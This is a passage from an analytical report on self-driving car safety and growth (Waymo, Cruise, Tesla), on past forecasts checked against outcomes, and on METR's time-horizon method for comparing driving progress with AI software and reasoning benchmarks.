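Neither comparison fully adjusts for the type of road. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. This suggests that Waymo does a larger share of its driving on slow streets, where crashes tend to be milder, but nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to check this.

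Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 cars were empty, so there were fewer people who could be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. The similar reductions in airbag and injury crashes support this reply.

Streetsblog USA (2026) calls the standard of the average human driver "way too low", because that average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average driver shows their effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The Swiss Re comparison with the newest human-driven cars partly answers the criticism, but that group also includes drunk drivers.

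Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said the results show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

Together, the studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the places where they operate, but they provide much less evidence about how fast the cars are improving.

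### Growth in miles and rides

Waymo's mileage has grown much faster than its safety record has changed. The company had driven its first million miles without a driver by early 2023. The table compares the miles driven in each period with the miles driven in the same period a year earlier. The figures for 2023 and 2024 are calculated from the crash counts and rates in the IIHS study.

| Period | Driverless miles | A year earlier | Growth | Doubling time |
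|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 million | 9 million | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| 2025 | 121 million | 40 million | 3.0-fold | 7.5 months |
| January–June 2026 | 101 million | 46 million | 2.2-fold | 10.6 months |

Growth has slowed each year, so the mileage isn't following a single exponential. Growth in the running total also slowed, from doubling every 5.6 months between June 2024 and June 2025 to doubling every 8 months in the following year.

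Quarterly figures suggest an even sharper slowdown. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives a total of 127 million miles at the end of September 2025. Waymo's cars therefore drove about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025 and 44 million in the fourth, then about 50 million in each of the next two. But these totals cover only the five metropolitan areas in the safety comparison. According to Waymo's news page, it was also carrying passengers in San Diego, San Antonio and Tampa in 2026, so its full quarterly mileage was higher and may still have been growing.

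Waymo's weekly paid rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a doubling time of five months. Harvey suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026, in line with that trend. Waymo averaged about 1.8 million miles a week in the first half of 2025 and a little over 4 million in March 2026. If rides grew at the same rate as miles, there were only about 550,000 a week by then.

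Waymo has to keep adding cars to increase its total mileage, because it can't get many more miles out of each one. A recall in June 2026 covered nearly 4,000 of its robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). At 4 million miles a week in total, each would drive about 1,000 miles a week.

### Cruise's rise and closure

Cruise's driverless mileage grew faster than Waymo's, increasing about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months. Anyone who judged ability by mileage would have ranked Cruise ahead of Waymo.

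*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crash rates, including minor contact, in Waymo's and Cruise's early driverless service in San Francisco. Waymo had about 14 crashes per million miles, close to the rate for human Uber drivers, while Cruise had about 60. Cruise's sample was small, at roughly 750,000 miles, but its rate still implies about 45 crashes, too many for chance to explain the fourfold difference.

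Cruise's crashes also multiplied as its fleet grew, from three driverless crashes serious enough to report in 2022 to 38 in 2023, according to Teoh and colleagues. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, California suspended the company's permits, and Cruise stopped its driverless service. General Motors closed the robotaxi programme in December 2024. A curve fitted to Cruise's mileage up to September 2023 would not have predicted the suspension or the closure.

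### What growth in use says about ability

Growth in use depends partly on how well the cars drive. A company can't run thousands of driverless cars for long if they keep crashing or getting stuck. Waymo has added cities without a clear rise in its crash rate, which is evidence that its system works on more kinds of road than it did in 2020. But the speed of growth also depends on money, permits, factories and demand. If Waymo's owner doubled its budget for cars, mileage could double with the same software. A company might also limit its fleet, even if the system is good enough, because it loses money on every ride.

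Remote assistance makes it harder to judge how well driverless cars drive on their own. A Waymo car can request information from a human when it encounters something unusual, and the company says this is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rate therefore measures the software and the staff together. If the cars went from requesting help once every 100 miles to once every 1,000 miles, their ability to drive alone would have improved tenfold, but their mileage and crash rate might not change. Miles per request would be the driverless equivalent of miles per disengagement, though companies could define a request in different ways.

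Remote staff can also make mistakes. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing lights and extended stop arms, then asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody crashed, so the episode does not count toward the crash rate.

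Waymo had already issued a software fix for passing school buses, which it said was fully in place by 17 November 2025. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The later incidents might mean that the fix failed, or they might partly reflect more cars meeting more buses. Distinguishing these explanations would require the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars encountered before and after the fix.

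## Forecasts for self-driving cars checked against what happened

Merkel tested his reliability models against several months of data he had held back. Public forecasts about self-driving cars extend much further into the future, and the predicted dates for several have now passed. Some forecasters extended a measured trend, while others relied on judgement or on how well they had seen a car drive.

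### Counting every disengagement as a death

One way to forecast from California's reports is to extend the curve of miles per disengagement until it reaches the distance people drive between crashes or deaths. Piekniewski (2019), in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2019 update*, plotted disengagements against human crashes and deaths, but only because "this is the only comparison we have". He warned that the cars might be somewhat safer than his chart indicated, or much less safe.

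Waymo's miles per disengagement rose from 5,128 in 2016 to 11,017 in 2018, a doubling time of 22 months. Americans drive an average of 84 million miles per death. Waymo would need 12.9 more doublings to reach that number (log2(84,000,000/11,017)), and would get there in 2041 if each doubling took 22 months. The table repeats the calculation with other targets.

| Assumption behind the target | Miles per disengagement needed | Doublings after 2018 | Date reached |
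|---|---|---|---|
| Every disengagement would have been a death | 84 million | 12.9 | 2041 |
| Every disengagement would have been a police-reported crash | 300,000 | 4.8 | early 2027 |
| One disengagement in 1,000 would have been a death | 84,000 | 2.9 | late 2023 |
| Waymo can remove its safety drivers at the level Roth gives | 30,000 | 1.4 | early 2021 |

Every row uses the same starting point and growth rate, yet the dates span 20 years. Each tenfold increase in the target adds six years. The first row is the least realistic, because most takeovers would not have ended in a crash, let alone a death.

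Waymo's later record shows how large the error can be. Its test cars averaged only 19,234 miles per disengagement in 2025. By June 2026, its driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles without causing a known fatal crash, which implies at least 90 million miles per such crash with 95% confidence. That is more than 4,000 times the distance per disengagement, though the two figures come from different cars and software.

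A correct date can also look wrong when the target is vague. *Update on Self-Driving Cars* (2023) describes a visit to Google around 2015, when staff proudly said they had switched from counting interventions per mile to counting miles per intervention. Full self-driving by 2020 seemed plausible to the visitor. Waymo did open a paid driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, as its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov recalled in a University of Michigan interview. The 2020 date was therefore correct if the target was a taxi service in one city, but not if it was self-driving cars taking over the roads.

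### Musk's million cars

In April 2019 Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million cars on the road in 2020 with self-driving hardware so reliable that "no one needs to pay attention". The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a long-standing sceptic, quoted the prediction from an article in *The Ringer*, which described it as Level 5, meaning the cars could drive on any road at any time.

Tesla did not begin public robotaxi rides until 22 June 2025, in about 20 square miles of Austin (Teslarati, *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs*, 2026). Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, reported in August that the fleet there appeared to be operating fully autonomously. By 17 November, Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas (Teslarati, *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever*, 2026),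 though some may not have been carrying passengers.

Musk's forecast depended on the software becoming reliable within a year or so. In spring 2022, well after his deadline, the owners' tracker recorded only 128 miles per critical disengagement. If a car must average about 30,000 miles per disengagement before it can drive without a safety driver, Tesla was still nearly eight doublings short. At Roth's estimate of roughly one doubling a year, closing that gap would take about eight years.

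A passenger would hardly notice the difference between a car that averages 128 miles per critical disengagement and one that averages 30,000. On a ten-mile trip, the first has a 92% chance of needing no safety intervention and the second has a 99.97% chance, so both would probably give a flawless demonstration. But a fleet of a thousand cars, each making 20 such trips a day, would have about 1,500 critical disengagements a day with the first system and about seven with the second.

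Tesla's recent growth in Texas is another poor basis for extrapolation. The company had only 42 vehicles registered there in late May 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026), so the total doubled about every five weeks up to 17 November. At that rate, Tesla would have a million by autumn 2027. But it can add its first thousand cars in large batches, such as the 200 Cybercabs it registered in one day, and it still has to build the other 998,000. Its planned building near Berlin, designed for up to a million Cybercabs a year, isn't due to start production until 2029.

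### Urmson's small deployments

Chris Urmson helped pioneer Google's self-driving cars before founding Aurora, a self-driving software company. In a June 2019 interview with *Slate*, quoted in Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected "a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles" within five years and thought it would take 30 to 50 years for self-driving cars to be everywhere.

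The first part of Urmson's forecast came true. Cruise alone had about 400 cars in 2023, and Waymo was providing about 50,000 paid rides a week by May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. But the forecast was fairly safe, because Waymo had already run cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix in 2017, and Urmson had allowed a wide range. Going from 300 vehicles to 3,000 takes more than three doublings.

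Nobody can judge the second part of Urmson's forecast before 2049, but it implies slower growth than there has been so far. Waymo drove about 40 million driverless miles in 2024, and reaching the 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year would take 16 doublings. Urmson's dates imply one doubling every 18 to 33 months, but Waymo's annual mileage has recently doubled every 6 to 11 months. He could still be right if Waymo's growth keeps slowing.

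### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. That April he put the probability at 60%, and he made about a dozen similar bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed. Christiano (2023), in *Self-driving car bets*, reported that he had lost and that Phoenix was the only city he thought might count.

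Christiano reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people were too sure existing limitations would last, rather than extrapolating a measured trend. Three people who worked on self-driving cars told him that even 50% seemed crazy.

Because the bets all depended on the same event, losing a dozen of them is little more evidence than losing one. The chance of fewer than ten cities was 40% on Christiano's 60% forecast and 90% on a sceptic's 10% forecast. The result favours the sceptic by a factor of 2.25, which is fairly weak evidence. In hindsight, Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

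Christiano attributes part of his mistake to the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he found much larger than results on academic benchmarks suggest. Musk made the same mistake more severely. Christiano's forecast of ten cities seems to have come true about three years late, while Musk's forecast of a million cars is already six years overdue.

In the discussion below his post, Christiano gave a new median forecast of January 2026, two and a half years away, for a service that any member of the public could hail in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He also accepted an even-odds bet on July 2028. In a 2026 follow-up, he noted that Waymo listed 11 cities, all among the 50 largest, but thought at least a few still had waiting lists. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, and UA.News reported 15 markets in December.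 Christiano's median was therefore too early by months at most, unless many of those cities still had waiting lists.

Some of the original bets set a harder target, requiring a service to cover more than half of a city's commutes. Coverage is the share of days on which the cars can run multiplied by the share of commute end points inside the service area. A service that ran on 95% of days and covered half of the end points would score 47.5% and fail. Christiano's median forecast for ten cities to meet this target was January 2027.

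### Kokotajlo's million rides a day

Kokotajlo (2023), in *AGI is easier than robotaxis*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might come before robotaxis. He defined AGI as a program that could replace a human remote worker and do every important task better than the best humans. He would count robotaxis as having arrived once they provided at least a million fairly normal rides a day without a human monitoring them, ready to take over. He said he hadn't chosen the number very carefully, but meant it to indicate a profitable, regular business with no catch.

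His first argument was that companies could scale up models much more easily in data centres than in cars. He estimated that a neural network ten times larger would add tens of thousands of dollars to the price of a Tesla and cut its range by 6%. His second was that a driving error can kill someone, whereas a remote worker can usually apologise for a mistake or fix it. The main counterargument he considered was that AGI needs many more skills than driving does, so some are probably harder.

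Kokotajlo also said he would change his mind if hard data showed that the number of self-driving cars was growing tenfold, or even doubling, each year. Commenters replied that Cruise's cumulative mileage was growing about tenfold a year. He accepted this and moved his forecast for a million rides a day to 2025. Another commenter extended the same curve to almost a trillion cumulative miles by the end of 2027, but said growth would probably slow before then.

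Calculating the fleet needed would have exposed the problem. If a running total of miles grows tenfold a year and reaches a trillion, 900 billion of those miles are driven in the final year. At 1,000 miles per car per week, roughly what Waymo's cars drive, that would take about 17 million cars, while Cruise had 400.

Cruise stopped its driverless service a few months later. The *New York Times* then reported that the company had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that they intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kokotajlo concluded that his original view had been right. But according to a comment on *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, Vogt replied that this was how often the cars requested remote help, which doesn't mean they had nearly crashed.

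Cruise's collapse showed that one company's growth rate was a poor basis for forecasting the whole industry. The collapse wasn't a good reason to dismiss the industry either, since Waymo's annual mileage roughly tripled in 2025 and was still more than doubling in early 2026. That growth meets Kokotajlo's test if mileage can stand in for the number of cars.

His date was still wrong. Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 2026, or about 71,000 a day. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives about 51,000 a day for California alone in September. Waymo's weekly total would have to double almost four times to reach a million rides a day. Its rides have doubled about every seven months since May 2024, and at that rate it would reach a million a day in mid-2028. If rides grew at the slower rate that its mileage did in early 2026,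 it would take about a year longer.

### Stewart's share of all driving

Stewart (2025), in *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, estimated that Waymo drove 27 million miles in 2024. He assumed that this was a quarter of all autonomous driving in America, so about one in 30,000 American miles was autonomous. Reaching every mile would take 15 doublings, which would happen by 2039 at one doubling a year, the rate he mentions as an example.

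His estimate for Waymo was too low, since the crash data imply about 40 million miles. But in an exponential forecast, starting a third too low delays the result by only about seven months. The growth rate matters far more, because the calculation applies it 15 times. If mileage doubled every 5.6 months, as Waymo's did in 2024, autonomous cars would do all US driving by 2031. If it doubled every 10.6 months, as in early 2026, they would do so by 2037.

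Growth has to slow as the cars' share of all driving nears 100%, so a forecast growth rate that was too low for 2025 may still be too high over the long run. Mileage also overstates how much human driving the cars replace. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive in California. If half of all robotaxi miles continued to be driven without passengers, the cars would have to drive twice as far to carry the same number of people, which would take one more doubling of mileage.

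### Late success or unsolved problem?

Some people see Waymo's service as proof that self-driving works, though it came later than promised. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) points to the company's low rate of injury crashes and its plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028. *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* called an earlier version of Waymo's safety results "pretty darn good" but said independent analysis would be welcome, and the IIHS study later provided some. Christiano wrote in 2026 that people in San Francisco now use Waymo because they like it rather than for the novelty. McKinsey's *The inflection point has arrived* presents a similar view from Waymo, which has an interest in promoting it.

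Karpathy said in his October 2025 interview that self-driving was nowhere near done. He would call it done when it operates on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. He pointed to the small fleets, the high costs and the remote staff. A year later Waymo still had only a few thousand cars, and at its pace in the first half of 2026 it was driving about one in every 16,000 miles driven in the United States.

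In November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three drove into a construction zone on 5 November and another tried the next day to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market that had them. The company said the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, but the state called its freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because such incidents kept happening.

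Similar incidents had occurred in May, and in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars over the risk of driving in construction zones. The November incidents suggest that the recall did not fully fix the problem, and repeated failures are stronger evidence of an unsolved problem than a single mistake would be. These failures don't appear in the injury figures that supporters cite.

Most of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Waymo has built a working driverless taxi service, despite the freeway ban and its small fleet. It hasn't built a car that can drive everywhere, and its low crash rate on city streets is little evidence that it soon will.

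A bet between two programmers, John Carmack and Jeff Atwood, uses the stricter target of Level 5. Atwood writes in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that Carmack wins if Level 5 cars are commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Such cars must handle all conditions except natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo could reach a hundred cities by then and Carmack would still lose if its cars had to stay off certain roads or stop for snow. When the University of Michigan asked Dolgov how long Level 5 would take, he said he tended to avoid specific predictions.

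## METR's comparison of driving with software and other tasks

Roth, Stewart and the other forecasters each extrapolated from driving data alone. In July 2025, METR compared Tesla's driving software with AI systems that write code, solve mathematics problems and operate computers. It measured them all in human working time and estimated how quickly each field was improving.

### The time horizon

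METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of one hour has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, even if the system finishes it in five minutes.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 software and research tasks. One of the shortest, which takes people three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. The longest take up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers used the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. The model assumes that its chance of success, p, follows a logistic curve:

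p = 1/(1 + e^(−β log2(h/t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR's average β is about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

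Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons of leading systems released from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days (95% interval: 166 to 240). They trust this trend more than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the horizons together.

### Nine benchmarks with less data

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* reused public benchmarks that already had scores for many AI systems, because timing people on hundreds of tasks is slow. It describes nine such benchmarks, in addition to METR's own tasks and the Tesla data.

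| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing open-source software | Estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | Kwa's typical times on similar problems: 8, 20 or 40 minutes, by difficulty |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | Kwa's times on 28 problems |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | A 180-minute exam, divided among its 15 questions |
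| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | Two experts' times for each question |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from its screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Public records of people doing the tasks |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | Length of the video |
| RLBench | Robot manipulation | Length of demonstrations |

For some benchmarks, METR had scores on individual tasks or on separate difficulty levels, so it could estimate both h and β. It chose the values that made the observed scores most likely. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

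Other benchmarks had only one overall score per system, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and β. For these, METR assumed that β was 0.6, as on its own tasks, and then found the horizon at which the predicted average score equalled the actual one.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 5-, 20- and 80-minute tasks, and the shortcut assumes a β of 0.6. A system that scores 60% would get a horizon of about 36 minutes, which is within the range of task lengths. A system that scores 90% would get 6.4 hours, nearly five times the length of the longest task. If the true β were 1.2, the horizon for a 90% score would be only 2.4 hours. METR found this kind of error on LiveCodeBench, where the shortcut overestimated the horizon of a high-scoring system because the true β was much higher than 0.6. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut came within a factor of two of the full method, and usually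 within 25%.

The method also fails if longer tasks aren't harder. METR left a benchmark out of the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half the systems, which ruled out Video-MME. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would give it a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, mostly because the difficulty of the questions depends little on the length of the video.

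### How METR converted miles to hours

Driving has no list of tasks with human times, so METR used a separate procedure on data from the FSD Community Tracker.

1. Take the average distance between disengagements for each software version, leaving out versions with few city or highway miles.
2. Adjust the average as if half the miles were in cities and half on highways.
3. Convert miles to time, assuming 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. One mile of each takes three minutes in total, so the average speed is 40 mph.
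4. Multiply by ln 2, or 0.693.

METR counts an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, with a mean time k between them, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/k). That chance is one half when t = k ln 2, which explains the last step.

Suppose a version averages 31 miles between disengagements of any kind and 464 miles between critical ones, figures quoted from the tracker in 2025.

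| Event counted | Miles between events | Time at 40 mph | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any disengagement | 31 | 46.5 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Critical disengagement | 464 | 11.6 hours | 8 hours |

The horizon changes fifteenfold depending on which events are counted. The best systems METR measured in software and mathematics had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes at the time, so driving was behind them by one count and ahead by the other. METR mentions only "disengagements", which suggests that it counted all of them.

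The choice between the two distances affects the doubling time unless both grow by the same factor. They can move in opposite directions. In Roth's data, critical disengagements became slightly rarer from version 14.2 to 14.3, while more drives had a disengagement of some kind.

METR's equal weighting of city and highway miles can also hide most of an improvement on highways. A car that averages 20 miles between disengagements in cities and 200 on highways would average 36 on METR's mix, and doubling its highway figure would raise that average only to 38. The same car would get through an hour of highway driving without a disengagement 74% of the time, but an hour of city driving only 22% of the time, even though both take a human an hour. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) suggests that human time may not be the best scale for robotics, and the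 difference between these two success rates illustrates the problem.

### What METR found

METR estimated that the horizon for driving doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Horizons in software, mathematics and science questions were doubling every two to six months. For operating a computer by sight or using websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in those fields but growing at similar rates. METR concluded that "in no domain we examined is progress clearly sub-exponential".

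Even within software, the doubling time depends on who supplied the figures for how long the tasks take humans. For systems released in 2024, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 143 days on their own tasks and around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. They suspect that the engineers' estimates for SWE-bench were too low for the easier tasks, because an engineer who knows the code needs much less time than an outsider. On a few of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

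METR warned that each benchmark's result was noisy, but said the evidence was stronger taken together. This supports the claim that software isn't an outlier, which rests on several benchmarks, more than it supports the driving result, which rests on one company's product.

### What a few Tesla versions can show

By July 2025 the tracker had about three years of data. In Roth's figures by version, miles per critical disengagement rose from 128 in spring 2022 to 395 in May 2025. The end-point formula gives a doubling time of just under two years, close to METR's estimate even though METR probably counted all disengagements.

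An exponential curve through the end points gives about 200 miles for mid-2023, and a straight line gives about 230, compared with an actual figure of 208. Both miss the April 2025 figure of 209 by a wide margin, so these versions don't distinguish exponential growth from linear growth. Progress in driving looked neither clearly exponential nor clearly sub-exponential.

METR's 20-month doubling time was also a poor forecast. At that rate, 395 miles in May 2025 would have grown to about 620 miles by June 2026, but the tracker's average for version 14 by then was about three times that.

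METR draws its trend lines using only systems whose horizon exceeds every earlier one, which makes a slowdown harder to see. Such a series can level off but never fall, and a lucky early result stays in it. If METR had applied this rule to the tracker in late 2025, it would have kept the early spike for version 14.1 as the record and excluded the lower figures that followed.

### METR's own caveats

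METR acknowledged that people may use Tesla's FSD only in conditions they know it can handle. It considered the lack of Waymo data a bigger problem, since Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR didn't know how to interpret the claim and said Waymo doesn't publish the data METR needed.

California's reports do give miles per disengagement for Waymo's test cars, though that record has many problems. At METR's speeds, Waymo's 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020 converts to a horizon of about 520 hours, 65 times the higher Tesla figure above. Waymo's doubling time from 2016 to 2020 was 19 months, almost the same as METR's for Tesla. But the 2020 figure is still Waymo's highest reliable yearly figure, so a trend line that keeps only new records would be flat from 2020 to 2025. If METR had used Waymo's data, it might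 have found one domain with sub-exponential progress, although the cause could have been the new vehicle and the exemption for deployed cars.

The benchmarks may instead make progress look faster than it is across all work. METR thinks it plausible that people create benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, so developers can train on similar ones. Driving was the only field in the study measured outside a benchmark. Its slower growth could mean that driving is harder to improve, or that progress in every field is slower on real tasks than on benchmarks. METR's data can't show which explanation is correct.

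### Software doubling times in 2026

In January 2026 METR revised its estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The table shows how many days the horizon took to double under each version.

| Systems released | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

For the first row, METR kept its old estimates for the earliest systems because it hadn't tested those systems on the new tasks. Driving's doubling time of 20 months is about three times the one since 2019 and nearly seven times the one since 2024. Adding the newer Tesla versions would narrow the gap, since the tracker's doubling time from 2022 to 2026 is about a year.

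Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR believes the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The lengths of the longest tasks are also the least certain, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

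In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6, the leading system at the time, had a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut this to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also tried replacing the system's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. This made its record strictly better, but its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper.

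On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR has too few long tasks that the best systems fail. Similarly, the record of a driverless fleet with almost no deaths can show that the fleet has passed a certain level of safety, but not by how much.

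A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no available scale for AI capability has units of equal size, so whether progress counts as exponential depends on the measure.

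### Is software progress following an S-curve?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading systems, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, lists the final version of the paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

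Ge and colleagues' S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR minimised errors in its logarithm. A ten-minute error is trivial for a system with a three-hour horizon and enormous for one with a two-second horizon, but their comparison counts both equally, so the fit depends almost entirely on the newest systems. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast.

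An S-curve of this kind reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. On METR's original tasks, the best horizon was 94 minutes in April 2025 and 138 minutes in August, so a June inflection implies a ceiling of about 3 to 4.5 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025 and the fit didn't include, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. This alone is weak evidence against the curve, because METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on the measure's limitations that the true figure could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

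Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon is much stronger evidence against the curve. It comes from the revised tasks, which lengthened GPT-5's horizon by 55%, but raising the curve's ceiling by 55% would bring it only to about seven hours. The estimate for Opus 4.6 without public tasks is also close to seven hours, so one could still defend the curve on this result. But the need for a 16-hour warning three months later makes it hard to believe that progress was levelling off at seven hours.

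In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander also cites the first system released after the analysis as evidence against the S-curve. He accepts that all exponential growth eventually ends, but sees no reason to expect it to end just when someone fits a curve. Without a good understanding of what drives a trend, he would expect it to last about as long again as it already has. By this rule, after seven years of rapid AI progress, the trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years.

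Waymo's disengagement record shows how little this rule protects against an unexpected break in a trend. In 2020 Waymo's exponential trend had lasted four years, so the rule would have given it an 80% chance of lasting another year, but it broke in 2021. One break that had a 20% chance of happening doesn't refute the rule, but the cause was a new vehicle, which could not have been predicted from the length of the trend.

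Ge and colleagues also propose a model that is harder to dismiss than the single S-curve. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. The inflection points are in November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. In this model, reasoning kept overall progress looking exponential while gains in the basic model slowed, and the exponential trend would need another breakthrough of similar size to continue. Ge and colleagues assume that the two abilities multiply, and they say this assumption still needs substantial work to validate.

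METR replies to S-curve forecasts in general that it has seen no slowdown in its data, and that without one, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four trends to METR's revised data. Exponential growth, two more flexible curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well. The exponential, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028. A curve with accelerating growth reaches it in November 2027, and the one that levels off almost never does. A METR researcher replied that the data back to 2019 would probably favour exponential or slightly faster growth. Moss then added the older systems, and the quality of the fits still barely differed.

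The two-part model of Ge and colleagues gives much the same forecast as METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off. By then, the best systems had already reached the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

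## When doubling times from different fields can be compared

METR estimates a doubling time of 20 months for driving and two to six months for software and reasoning, which suggests that driving improves several times more slowly. But part of such a gap can come from differences in the units, the standard of success or the choice of systems. Two fields with the same doubling time can also reach their goals many years apart.

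### Units

If one measure is a power of another, A = B^k, then A doubles k times whenever B doubles once, so A's doubling time is 1/k as long. For example, halving the width of a transistor lets four fit where one did before. If the width halves every four years, the number per chip doubles every two, and both figures describe the same progress.

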